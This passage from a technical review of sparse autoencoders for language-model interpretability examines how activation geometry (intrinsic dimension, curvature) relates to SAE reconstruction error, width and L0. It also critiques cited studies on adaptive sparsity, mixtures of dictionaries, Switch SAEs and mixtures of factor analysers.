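Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for these effects in trained SAEs. They measured the error of all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 68 layers between them. On separate text, they also computed four geometric measures for each layer:

- Intrinsic dimension, from the ratio of the distances to an activation's second-nearest and nearest neighbours.
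- Multi-scale curvature. They fitted a flat piece to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, and recorded how much more of the variance lies outside the piece in the larger neighbourhood.
- Tangent variation, which measures the angles between flat pieces fitted at neighbouring activations.
- Heterogeneity, which is how much the estimated dimension varies within a neighbourhood of 50 activations.

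Most layers have SAEs of only two shared widths, 16K and 65K atoms in the smaller model and 16K and 128K in the larger. Two widths are too few to separate a floor from a power law, so Zaher and colleagues fitted the power law without the floor term $B$ at every layer. Omitting the floor lowers the fitted exponent. In the table for GPT-4, for example, total error falls from 0.48 to 0.39 between 16,384 and 131,072 atoms. A fit without a floor gives an exponent of 0.10, although the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.18.

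At 50 active latents, multi-scale curvature alone explains 98 per cent of the variation in this apparent exponent across the layers of the 2B model and 93 per cent across those of the 9B model. Layers with higher curvature gain less from width. But curvature also changes smoothly with depth, and so might anything else that affects SAEs. Zaher and colleagues therefore compared geometry with curves that depend only on a layer's depth. They split the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted each block from the others, leaving out the layers next to it. The table gives the $R^2$ on all layers and on the held-out blocks, where a negative value means a worse prediction than the average exponent:

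| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held out | 9B, all layers | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Cubic spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

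Geometry clearly does better than the depth curves on the held-out blocks, but the depth curves are weak baselines. They have to be extended across the missing layers without any data from them, whereas the geometric model uses measurements from those layers. A fairer comparison would use another quantity measured at every layer, such as the average length of the activations. After Zaher and colleagues removed the smooth trend with depth, geometry did not predict the remaining variation in held-out blocks, and depth did not predict the variation that geometry left unexplained.

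The relationship transfers between the models. A regression on curvature fitted to the 2B model predicts the 9B model's exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and the reverse prediction reaches 0.97. However, both models belong to one family, and neighbouring layers are so similar that the 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent observations.

How much the curvature measure reflects curvature is also uncertain. The measure can rise where two flat planes cross, although nothing bends there, and so can the slope of the count of nearby points. Noise can also raise the measure. Thirty neighbours can differ from the central activation in at most 30 directions, so a flat piece with about 20 dimensions accounts for most of their variance, but 200 neighbours can scatter in many more directions. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a curved feature from a union of flat pieces made by sparse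 linear features. Tangent variation has the same problem with crossings, and its correlation with multi-scale curvature is 0.98. Heterogeneity, the measure closest to the idea of strata with unequal dimensions, was the weakest predictor.

The SAEs' unequal training is another difficulty. Gemma Scope's SAEs with up to 16K atoms were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32K to 524K on 8 billion, and those with about a million on 16 billion. Gao and colleagues report that the number of tokens GPT-4 SAEs need to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of atoms. By this rule, SAEs with a million atoms would need about 60 billion tokens and those with 128K about 15 billion. Zaher and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between layers, but Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers of GPT2-Small need noticeably more tokens to converge. Undertraining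 could therefore lower the apparent exponent more at some layers than at others.

Only six layers, three in each model, have SAEs of enough different widths to fit a floor. Within each model, the layers with higher dimension and curvature have higher floors. Three layers would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so both models would match by chance one time in 36. The layers rank the same by dimension as by curvature, so we cannot use these floors to separate the two effects. Undertrained wide SAEs would also raise the fitted floor.

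### A test with known dimension and curvature

To separate the effects of dimension and bending, Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, choosing the dimension and the strength of the bending independently. Each manifold started as a flat piece of dimension 4 to 16. They bent 137 of them by adding waves in random directions and left the other 13 flat. On each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096 atoms, using the same stopping rule for every width.

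Their regressions cover the 113 curved manifolds of dimension 7 or more. A manifold of dimension $d$ has $d$ tangent directions and can bend in up to $d(d+1)/2$ others. At dimension 6 this makes at most 27 directions, which 32 active atoms can span, but at dimension 7 it can be 35. The table shows how much of the variance each property explains:

| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
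| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error remaining at 4,096 atoms | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

This agrees well with the calculation for flat pieces, where dimension determines how fast the error falls and curvature determines its size. It also suggests why curvature predicts the apparent exponent in Gemma so well, since a larger residual error flattens the fitted slope. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002.

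The experiment is stronger evidence than the regressions across layers because it sets curvature directly. But each SAE could use all its active latents for one manifold, while a real SAE has to divide them among many features. The error can also fall further with more than 4,096 atoms. In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves a residual even with infinitely many atoms, because any sum of $k$ atoms lies in a flat subspace. This seems mistaken, since more atoms can cover the manifold in smaller pieces, and the residual shrinks with the square of the pieces' size. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that the residual falls only slowly over the widths they could train, and they leave open whether it persists at infinite width.

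### Error that stays constant with width

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation. The part of the error that the map predicts, called the linear error, made up between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

At a fixed L0, increasing SAE width shrank the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant in the two middle layers studied, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the other four layers for which Zaher and colleagues later fitted floors, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available to check this.

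Several tests suggest that the nonlinear error isn't just linear features that the SAE has yet to learn. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Replacing the encoder with a stronger search algorithm reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

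Curvature could cause the error that stays constant as SAEs widen. When chords approximate the circle above, their reconstructions lie slightly inside it. A linear map can predict the average inward shift, but not how the shift varies as the activation moves from one chord to the next. Both the average shift and the variation should shrink if a wider SAE adds atoms to the curve. So if curvature causes the constant error, either wider SAEs use their new atoms for other features, or the curved features have so many dimensions that the extra atoms make little difference. Dense noise could also explain the constant error, and Engels and colleagues did not relate the error to any geometric measure. Their evidence on width also comes from the Gemma Scope SAEs that Zaher and colleagues used, so undertraining may have affected both studies in the same way.

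Curvature is less likely to explain the remaining linear error. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total error of the layer 20 SAEs, and it levels off above the nonlinear part, which implies that some linear error would remain even at very large widths. The floor $B$ may therefore combine error from several sources. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs fail to learn some subspaces, and that a small dense component alongside the sparse dictionary might represent them.

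## Local dimension and the number of active latents per token

An SAE's main settings are its width and its L0, the number of active latents per token. If local dimension varies between tokens, perhaps L0 should vary with it, so that a token with a local dimension of 20 gets fewer active latents than one with a local dimension of 200. This would make sense if each active latent contributed one dimension.

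### When the two numbers agree

If an activation uses $k$ linearly independent atoms whose latents can vary independently, the nearby activations fill a flat piece of dimension $k$, so L0 and local dimension are both $k$.

If the latents depend on each other, only an inequality remains. Suppose that an SAE exactly reconstructs every activation on a patch of dimension $d$, using at most $k$ atoms for each. The patch then lies in a finite number of flat subspaces of dimension at most $k$. Finitely many subspaces of dimension below $d$ cannot cover it, so $k$ is at least $d$. There is no upper limit, and an SAE that makes errors can go below the lower one. The two numbers can therefore differ, for several reasons:

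- Latents may vary together. Suppose that a token of Python code activates ten latents, six of which always keep the same proportions. Those six contribute one dimension between them and the other four contribute one each. L0 is 10, but the local dimension is 5.
- Latents may be nearly on or off. Suppose that tokens of one kind always activate the same 50 perpendicular atoms. Ten of the latents have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other forty have one of 0.01. The dimension is 50 in principle, but only at distances below about 0.1. If the latents are normally distributed, fewer than one pair of activations in $10^{12}$ will be that close in the ten wide directions, so any feasible sample suggests a dimension of about 10.
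- The SAE may tile a curved feature. The diluted circle with twelve atoms has six active latents and a local dimension of 1. Shattering can have the opposite effect. If one atom at a time covers the surface of a sphere, L0 is 1 and the dimension is 2, at the cost of some reconstruction error.

### Measured dimensions and typical values of L0

Zaher and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26 at the six Gemma 2 layers for which SAEs of many widths exist. The Gemma Scope SAEs for these models activate an average of roughly 10 to 300 latents per token (their L0), and Bhalla and colleagues used L0 values from 64 to 256 for most of their Llama SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that L0 values below 100 are very common on Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAEs. Many SAEs thus activate several times as many latents per token as the estimated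 dimension.

An SAE that uses more active latents per token than the local dimension is not necessarily using too many. A curved piece of dimension 15 can bend in up to 120 further directions, so an SAE may need as many as 135 active latents to span it. For a piece of dimension 26, it may need as many as 377.

The estimates may also be too low. Zaher and colleagues sampled 50,000 activations per layer and compared the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from an activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If activations fill a $d$-dimensional piece evenly at this scale, then

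$$P(r_2/r_1 > m) = m^{-d}.$$

The ratio therefore gets closer to 1 as the dimension rises, with a median of 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0035 in 200. The formula requires the neighbours to be close enough for the piece to look flat and evenly filled, but in high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. If 50,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest to the centre is typically at 58 per cent of the radius. Estimates of this kind tend to be too low when the true dimension is high.

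Nearest neighbours are probably often the same word in similar contexts. The latents that identify the word then stay nearly constant and add nothing to the dimension, although they count towards L0. Zaher and colleagues also average the dimension estimate over each layer, after discarding the activations with the largest 5 per cent and smallest 5 per cent of norms. The dimension could therefore differ widely between tokens even where the average is 20. Their measure of heterogeneity, which is how much the estimate varies within neighbourhoods, is also averaged over each layer.

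### What each rule assumes

Makhzani and Frey (2013) proposed an early version of the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* and tested it on image classification. TopK fixes the number of active latents for every token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average and, after training, applies a single threshold to all latents.

The number of latents that pass this threshold depends on the activation's length as well as its content. If the encoder outputs are 3, 1.2 and 0.8 and the threshold is 1, two latents are active. Doubling the activation roughly doubles the outputs, so all three latents become active even though no feature has been added. The same happens with JumpReLU, although each latent has its own threshold. Rescaling all activations to the same length would remove this dependence on length.

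Hindupur and colleagues describe the differences between SAEs geometrically. An encoder first multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, which gives a vector $v$. It then replaces $v$ by the nearest point in some set $S$:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2.$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. If $v = (3, 1, -2)$, ReLU gives $(3, 1, 0)$ and TopK with $k = 1$ gives $(3, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which determines which latents are active.

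The set $S$ limits the shape of the region where a latent can be active. If a single latent is to respond to one concept and nothing else, this region has to match the concept's activations. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each SAE makes its own assumptions about the data:

| Rule | Region where a latent is active | Can separate concepts with a curved boundary | Can adapt to concepts of unequal dimension |
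|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | A union of pyramids | To some extent | No |

The pyramids arise because whether a latent is active under TopK depends on the values of the other latents. The table concerns single latents, but several ReLU latents together can still mark out a region that none of them could match alone.

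### Concepts of unequal dimension

To test the last column, Hindupur and colleagues generated five Gaussian clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each standing for a concept. The clusters had dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and similar total variances. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for every cluster, and the error on a cluster fell below 20 per cent of its variance only when $k$ exceeded its dimension. The six-dimensional cluster needed a $k$ of 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters of higher dimension and kept the error below 20 per cent on nearly all of them.

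The geometry alone does not explain why TopK needed so many latents. Suppose a dictionary has two opposite atoms for each axis of a Gaussian cluster, and only the largest coordinates are kept. About 32 per cent of the coordinates lie more than one standard deviation from zero, and they account for 80 per cent of the variance. About 40 active latents would therefore be enough for the 126-dimensional cluster. The trained SAEs did worse, perhaps because one dictionary had to serve all five clusters. The experiment shows that a fixed $k$ favours some concepts over others, but not that $k$ must equal the dimension.

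Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE that adapts its count and allows curved boundaries. SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, compares an activation with a set of learned landmarks $W_i$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\bigl(-\lambda \lVert x - W_i \rVert^2\bigr).$$

Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers summing to one that is nearest to its input. If the squared distances to three landmarks are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, and $\lambda = 1$, the latents are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the third landmark moves to a squared distance of 0.5, they become about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. The number of active latents depends on how many landmarks are about equally close. A larger $\lambda$ makes the latents sparser. An extra term in the loss pulls active landmarks towards the data.

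At one hyperparameter setting, SpaDE's L0 almost exactly matched the dimension of each of the five clusters. A close match is expected, since a point in a $d$-dimensional piece is generally a weighted average of $d + 1$ landmarks.

In a two-dimensional test with clusters at different distances from the origin, the researchers scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, while SpaDE scored 1.

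They then studied small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, where a TopK SAE needed different values of $k$ to reconstruct different parts of speech well. The best SpaDE latent for each part of speech reached an F1 of 1. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on activations of the vision model DINOv2 for ten image classes. SpaDE's latents were the most selective overall, with perfectly selective latents for four classes, including tench and French horn.

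Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts were all mutually exclusive. A noun is not also a verb, and each image in this set belongs to one class. Activations in a large language model, by contrast, typically combine many features, and landmarks are poor at separating features that are added together. L0 then also depends on how many features are present, so a token can need many latents even if every feature is one-dimensional.

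### Predicting the count from the input

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, keep the usual directions and change only how many of them a token may use, setting this number, $k$, by the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini score texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the last token's activation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the scores in Pythia-70M. An S-shaped function converts the predicted score into a $k$ between 20 and 320. A predicted score of 3.2 gives 95 latents, and a score of 9.2 gives 298.

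Yao and colleagues report that their SAE had lower reconstruction error than seven other types of SAE at equal sparsity, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It scored 0.62 overall on a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. It was about twice as effective as other SAEs at changing the intended fact.

AdaptiveK's gains may not come from adapting $k$. In the main experiments, all SAEs were trained on 250,000 activations, one per text, in batches of 2,048. That is only about 122 training steps, so the comparison partly measures which SAE learns fastest. SAEBench, a standard benchmark, uses 2,000 times as many activations. AdaptiveK also adds a sparsity penalty and a separate final stage of training. A useful control would keep everything else the same but assign the same values of $k$ to texts at random. The complexity score also doesn't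 measure local dimension, because it describes a whole text and comes from another model's judgement.

Two further proposals set the number of active latents in different ways. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) distributes a limited number of token-feature matches, so one token may receive more than another. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the count for each input together with the rest of the SAE. The learned count correlates with the complexity of images and texts, but the claimed reconstruction is only competitive with strong baselines, and the method requires more computation. A variable count therefore does not automatically improve reconstruction. Researchers can also preset a different sparsity for each expert in a mixture, or use blocks of unequal size.

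### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied synthetic activations with known features. Their smallest example had five perpendicular features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so an average of two were present at once. The first feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the correct directions but moved away from them. Its atoms for the other four features acquired a component of the first feature, whose sign matched that of the correlation.

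Mixing features in this way reduces the error when too few latents can be active. Suppose feature 1 appears alone in 40 per cent of activations, features 1 and 2 appear together in another 40 per cent, and neither appears in the rest. Both have strength 1, and only one latent may be active. With the true directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ as atoms, the squared error is 1 whenever both features are present, or 0.4 on average. If we replace $d_2$ with $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the error is zero, but no atom represents feature 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in a two-feature model, the SAE with the lowest error mixes the features.

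In a larger example, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of error against L0, a common way to compare SAEs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, also consider such plots insufficient.

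Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of about 200. The minimum was broad in Gemma, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low.

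Zaher and colleagues estimate a dimension between 15 and 26 for layers including layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The best L0 at that layer appears to be about eight to thirteen times as large. The correct L0 also depends on the SAE, so local dimension alone cannot determine it. With only 25 atoms for the 50 synthetic features, the correct L0 was 7.6 instead of 11, although the data and their local dimension had not changed.

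Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited their study to one-dimensional features. A curved feature has no single correct number of active latents, since the same circle can activate one, two or six depending on the code. Their measure would also miss tiling, because the 32 atoms that tile a circle form only 496 of the 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms.

### Whether a count for each token would help

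BatchTopK can vary the number of active latents to match the features present in each activation, while TopK uses a fixed number. If the five features in the small example were independent, three or more would be present in 32 per cent of activations. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ would have the right average, but it would have too few latents for these activations and would miss 21 per cent of all feature occurrences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately, but this calculation suggests that it would mix features even at the correct average.

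However, a variable count does not help if the average is too low. The mixing in the experiments occurred in BatchTopK SAEs, whose count already varies between tokens. The same could happen in AdaptiveK, where the researcher sets the range. If a simple text contained 150 features but got 95 latents, training would favor mixing the features. All texts share the same atoms, so the mixing would also affect complex texts that have enough latents.

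An adaptive scheme that chooses the number of latents by reconstruction error could even hide the fault. Mixed atoms reconstruct correlated features with fewer latents, so the scheme may arrive at a low L0 and look efficient. A scheme that followed local dimension would directly encourage mixing. The six Python latents that keep fixed proportions contribute one dimension, so the scheme would allot one latent to all six. If the six properties occur separately in other texts, the merged atom would misrepresent them there.

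Setting a threshold for each latent may work better than setting the number of active latents for each token. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that a BatchTopK SAE had too high an L0 for some latents and too low an L0 for others, which changing the overall L0 could not correct. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each threshold separately, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 in classification with a few latents. In the synthetic data, their L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalties. These results don't show whether the number of active latents follows local dimension. One could test this by grouping tokens by their number of active latents and estimating the dimension of the original activations in each group.

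## Mixtures of sparse dictionaries

Li and Sarwate train several small dictionaries, each with its own fixed number of active atoms, rather than varying the number within one dictionary. A gate weights the dictionaries differently for each activation. They conjecture that last-layer activations, which they call embeddings, lie in pieces whose dimension depends on the text's domain and on how hard the text is to predict. If so, the gate would ideally give more weight to sparse dictionaries on low-dimensional pieces and to denser ones on high-dimensional pieces.

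### Seven dictionaries and a gate

Models of this type are called mixtures of experts. The experts here are seven dictionaries of 32 atoms each. For an activation $x$, expert $e$ computes latents $z^{(e)}$ such that

$$x \approx z^{(e)} D^{(e)}, \qquad \lVert z^{(e)} \rVert_0 = s^{(e)}.$$

The rows of $D^{(e)}$ are the expert's atoms, and $s^{(e)}$, its number of non-zero latents, is 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32.

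The latents come from LISTA, a learned version of an iterative algorithm called ISTA. ISTA starts from $z = 0$ and repeats the step

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{shrink}_\theta\bigl(z + \eta\,(x - zD)D^\top\bigr).$$

The product $(x - zD)D^\top$ compares each atom with the unexplained part of the activation, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The shrink function then sets latents with magnitude below $\theta$ to zero and moves the others towards zero by $\theta$. LISTA runs a fixed number of these steps and learns the matrices in them. An SAE's encoder resembles the first step alone. Li and Sarwate keep the $s^{(e)}$ largest latents and set the rest to zero, and during training they treat this selection as the identity when computing gradients.

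The gate projects the activation to a shorter vector $q = W_q x$ with $Q$ entries, compares it with a learned key $k_e$ for each expert, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\sigma_e = \frac{q \cdot k_e}{\sqrt{Q}}, \qquad w_e = \frac{\exp(\sigma_e)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j)}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_e w_e\, z^{(e)} D^{(e)}.$$

Because the scores are linear in $x$, the activation's direction alone determines which expert gets the most weight, and its length determines how concentrated the weights are. If two experts have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the activation changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. The dictionaries have no constant term, so all their flat pieces pass through the origin. The mixtures of factor analysers in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead give each region its own centre.

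The number $s^{(e)}$ is an indirect measure of dimension. An expert that uses 8 of its 32 atoms has more than ten million possible supports, so it describes a large collection of eight-dimensional pieces within one 32-dimensional subspace. The gate also blends all seven experts' outputs, so a reconstruction can use up to 140 atoms.

Minimizing reconstruction error also doesn't push the gate toward sparse experts. With the same atoms, the best code with 32 active latents is at least as accurate as the best code with 8. A penalty on dense experts could push it toward them, but Li and Sarwate do not state their training loss.

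### Five strata from 3,000 texts

The data consist of 500 texts from each of six sources: film reviews from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, product reviews from Amazon, tweets, and news articles from AG News. Li and Sarwate fitted the mixture to last-layer activations of RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. An appendix gives results for BERT and GPT-3. They trained each mixture for 100 epochs.

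Li and Sarwate do not explain how a gate with seven outputs yields the five strata they fixed in advance. They may have clustered texts with similar gate weights, but a clustering algorithm set to return five groups will do so for any data.

For each stratum, the paper reports the intrinsic dimension, which it defines as the number of principal components needed to capture 75 per cent of the variance, and the average sparsity of the experts, weighted by the gate. If the gate gave all seven experts equal weight, the average sparsity would be 20.

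| Stratum | RoBERTa: dimension | RoBERTa: sparsity | Llama: dimension | Llama: sparsity | DeepSeek: dimension | DeepSeek: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20.7 | 2 | 18.4 | 4 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 11 | 20.2 | 16 | 18.6 | 9 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 19.7 | 4 | 11.7 | 3 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 13 | 20.5 | 16 | 19.1 | 12 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 19.5 | 13 | 17.1 | 8 | 22.9 |

Across the five strata in each model, the rank correlation between the two numbers is 1.0 for RoBERTa, 0.67 for Llama and −0.6 for DeepSeek. Li and Sarwate do not compute how the numbers are related, but these correlations can be calculated from their tables.

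The perfect correlation for RoBERTa is weaker evidence than it looks, because average sparsity varies by only about one atom, while neighbouring experts differ by four. All five averages are close to 20, and Li and Sarwate describe the use of experts in RoBERTa as fairly uniform. In Llama, the stratum with an average of 11.7 does have a low dimension, 4, but the stratum with the lowest dimension, 2, has an average of 18.4. In DeepSeek, the order is closer to reversed, but with five strata a correlation of −0.6 or lower occurs by chance about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a reverse relationship. The results for the three models do not show that the gate matches sparsity to dimension.

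The two numbers could differ even if the model were right. Suppose a region has 32 perpendicular atoms, and each activation uses a random 8 of them, with latents that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The pieces are eight-dimensional, but the variance is spread equally over 32 directions, so explaining 75 per cent of it takes 24 principal components. The count would also be 24 if every activation used all 32 atoms, because it depends on how the whole group spreads, not on its local dimension.

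### Strata or ordinary clusters

Li and Sarwate observe in three-dimensional plots that texts from similar sources tend to share a stratum, and that the sources separate more clearly in Llama and DeepSeek than in RoBERTa. Together with the differing component counts, this is reasonable evidence that activations form groups by kind of text and that these groups differ in spread. But the texts also differ in length by source, from long IMDB reviews to short Sentiment Treebank sentences, so the groups may partly reflect length instead of meaning.

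Clusters with different spreads can also lie on a single smooth manifold. Suppose the data form two clusters in a flat plane. The first has nine times as much variance along one axis as along the other, so a single component captures 90 per cent of its variance. The second is round and needs two components to reach 75 per cent. The method would assign them dimensions of 1 and 2, although the plane has dimension 2 everywhere. Running the whole procedure on clustered data from a smooth manifold would show how often it finds strata that do not exist.

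The study also does not compare the mixture with a single dictionary. The seven dictionaries have 224 atoms in total, so the natural baseline is one dictionary of 224 atoms with the same number active. Sums of a few atoms from this dictionary already form a union of flat pieces of different dimensions. If the mixture did not reconstruct activations better than this baseline, there would be little reason to think that each region needs its own atoms. Li and Sarwate's tables do not include reconstruction error for either model.

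Li and Sarwate do not test whether the edge of each piece lies in pieces of lower dimension, as a stratified space requires. A test would need activations from where the pieces meet and estimates of local dimension on either side. If the pieces do not touch, calling them strata adds little to calling them clusters of unequal dimension. Li and Sarwate acknowledge that the mathematical details of the structure remain to be investigated.

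In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address some of these gaps with a hybrid of an SAE and a variational autoencoder, whose encoder includes randomness. They prove that the model's global minima, the solutions with the lowest possible loss, recover certain kinds of data spread over a union of manifolds. In tests that include images and language model activations, they also report accurate estimates of manifold dimension, and sparser latents than those of SAEs of equal capacity with no loss of reconstruction quality. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum, and a union of manifolds need not meet the condition on edges either.

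### Switch SAEs

A comparison between a mixture and a single dictionary does exist for a design with another purpose. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split an SAE into smaller ones to save computation. In a large TopK SAE, the main cost is multiplying each activation by the encoder's full matrix. A Switch SAE has $N$ small TopK SAEs as experts and a router that computes a probability $p_i(x)$ for each. Only the most probable expert, $i^*$, processes the activation:

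$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\, E_{i^*}(x - b) + b.$$

Here $E_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and $b$ is a learned constant vector. Multiplying by the probability lets gradient descent train the router. With a fixed total number of atoms, the compute per activation falls roughly by a factor of $N$.

Mudide and colleagues also add a term to the loss that is lowest when every expert receives the same number of activations. This keeps all the experts in use, but it would also tend to make the regions similar in size, even if the natural pieces of the data are not. All experts also have the same number of active latents, so the method isn't designed to detect differences in dimension.

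The main result is that Switch SAEs trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT2-Small often matched the error of ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. At equal compute, a Switch SAE can have many more atoms. One with eight experts of 24,576 atoms each had lower error than a single SAE of 24,576 atoms over a wide range of L0.

At equal width the result reverses, and this comparison is more informative about geometry. Mudide and colleagues trained TopK and Switch SAEs with 64 active latents at 13 places in GPT2 and Gemma 2 2B, using eight experts in the Switch SAEs. The Switch SAE explained less variance at 12 of these places and the same amount at the other. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it explained 95.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 96.1 for TopK, so it left about 15 per cent more variance unexplained. For the attention output at layer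 8 of GPT2, it left about 28 per cent more unexplained.

If activation space consisted of regions with unrelated features, dividing the atoms among regions should do little harm, since each activation would need only the atoms of its own region. Features that occur in several regions waste atoms, because each expert needs its own copy. Suppose that 24,576 atoms are divided among 16 experts and that 100 features occur in every region. These features use 1,600 atoms, of which 1,500 (about 6 per cent of the dictionary) are redundant copies.

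Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicate atoms and found that 5 to 10 per cent of a Switch SAE's atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with about zero in TopK SAEs. With 16 experts, every pair of experts was also more similar than random blocks of the same size from a TopK SAE, although some experts were fairly distinct. This suggests that many features are common to several regions, which favours a shared dictionary over separate ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because a router trained to balance its load may split natural regions between experts and so create some of the duplication.

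### Experts that work together

Shared features are less of a problem if several experts can be active at once and their contributions add. An expert can then represent a feature instead of a region, so the model does not need a separate unit for every combination of features, as it would with landmarks.

SMIXAE, which Francel (2026) proposed for finding manifolds in language models without labels, has experts of this kind. As *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each expert applies LeakyReLU, a non-linear function that scales down negative values instead of removing them, and compresses the result to a few coordinates. Across a batch of activations, the model keeps the experts whose coordinate vectors are longest, and a shared decoder reconstructs the activations from their coordinates.

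SMIXAE differs most from a Switch SAE in giving each expert only a few coordinates. Each expert in a Switch SAE is a whole dictionary, whose latents still represent single directions. A SMIXAE expert can represent a circle by a point in a plane, where the vector's length indicates whether the feature is present and its angle gives the position on the circle. This matches the additive mixture of manifolds more closely than a gate that divides activations among regions. However, according to Fel and colleagues, Francel's paper notes that SMIXAE fails on a synthetic version of the additive mixture problem.

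## Mixtures of factor analysers

Unlike the mixtures of dictionaries, a mixture of factor analysers gives each region its own centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues fit such mixtures to activations from two language models, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

### The model

Factor analysis, a method from psychology, explains the correlations among many measurements by a few underlying factors and treats the remaining variation as separate noise in each measurement. Ghahramani and Hinton extended it to mixtures in 1996. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes the extension as a way to approximate a curved manifold with local linear pieces.

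An activation from region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

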